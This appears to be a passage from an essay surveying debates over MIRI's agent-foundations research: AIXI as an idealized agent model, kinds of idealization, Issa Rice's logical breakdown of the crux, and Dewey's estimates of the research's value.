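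This is strong evidence against a Galilean programme that should already be producing corrections, though research since 2017 has made the comparison with Solomonoff induction more informative. Dewey summarizes MIRI's basic case as the claim that engineers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing one, and that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. The evidence counts for less against this case, because a theory could help engineers avoid such mistakes without predicting any existing system's behaviour. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but Dewey considered this a much weaker reason for the research than MIRI's.

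The objection that other models disagree is strongest when someone presents one ideal agent as *the* model of advanced AI. *Modeling versus Implementation* never claims that AIXI covers every case, so it can accept the disagreement, but it then has to say which real systems are so much smarter than their surroundings that AIXI is the right model for them.

### What remains in dispute

If everyone said which kind of idealization they had in mind, Turner could no longer answer an objection to optimal policies by switching from a Galilean defence to a minimalist one, and Ngo would not expect Demski to defend a theory as exact as the theory of momentum. To answer Ngo's question about the limit, researchers would still have to find out whether AI systems behave more like ideal agents as they become more capable. They would also have to find out which goals training produces, since neither a more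 accurate model of optimization nor a simpler one specifies them.

People would also still disagree about method. Ngo wrote in 2020 that he was very excited about conceptual work on intelligence, even if it led only to an imprecise theory, but he wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Shah would still ask how anyone could build a safe system on an imprecise theory.

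Other disagreements have nothing to do with idealization. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Issa Rice reduces the claim that this research is the overwhelming priority in AI alignment to a logical formula:

$$A \land \big(B \lor (C \land D) \lor E\big)$$

$A$ is the claim that safety research on machine learning itself isn't promising. $B$ is that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help. $C$ is that researchers can find a precise theory, and $D$ is that they could use it to make AI safe. $E$ is that they can find a theory that predicts any agent's behaviour. The symbol $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or".

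The kinds of idealization bear on $B$ to $E$, but someone who accepts all four will still reject the conclusion if $A$ is false. Dewey's estimates show how much $A$ can matter. Dewey gave about a 20% chance that MIRI's research would significantly help in building safe AI if that research matured and people did relatively little other alignment research. Dewey lowered the figure to about 10% after taking other research into account, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

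The commenter, presumably Manheim, says MIRI gave up the work largely because progress was so slow that, as systems based on language models developed, its researchers no longer thought they could build reliable agents in time.
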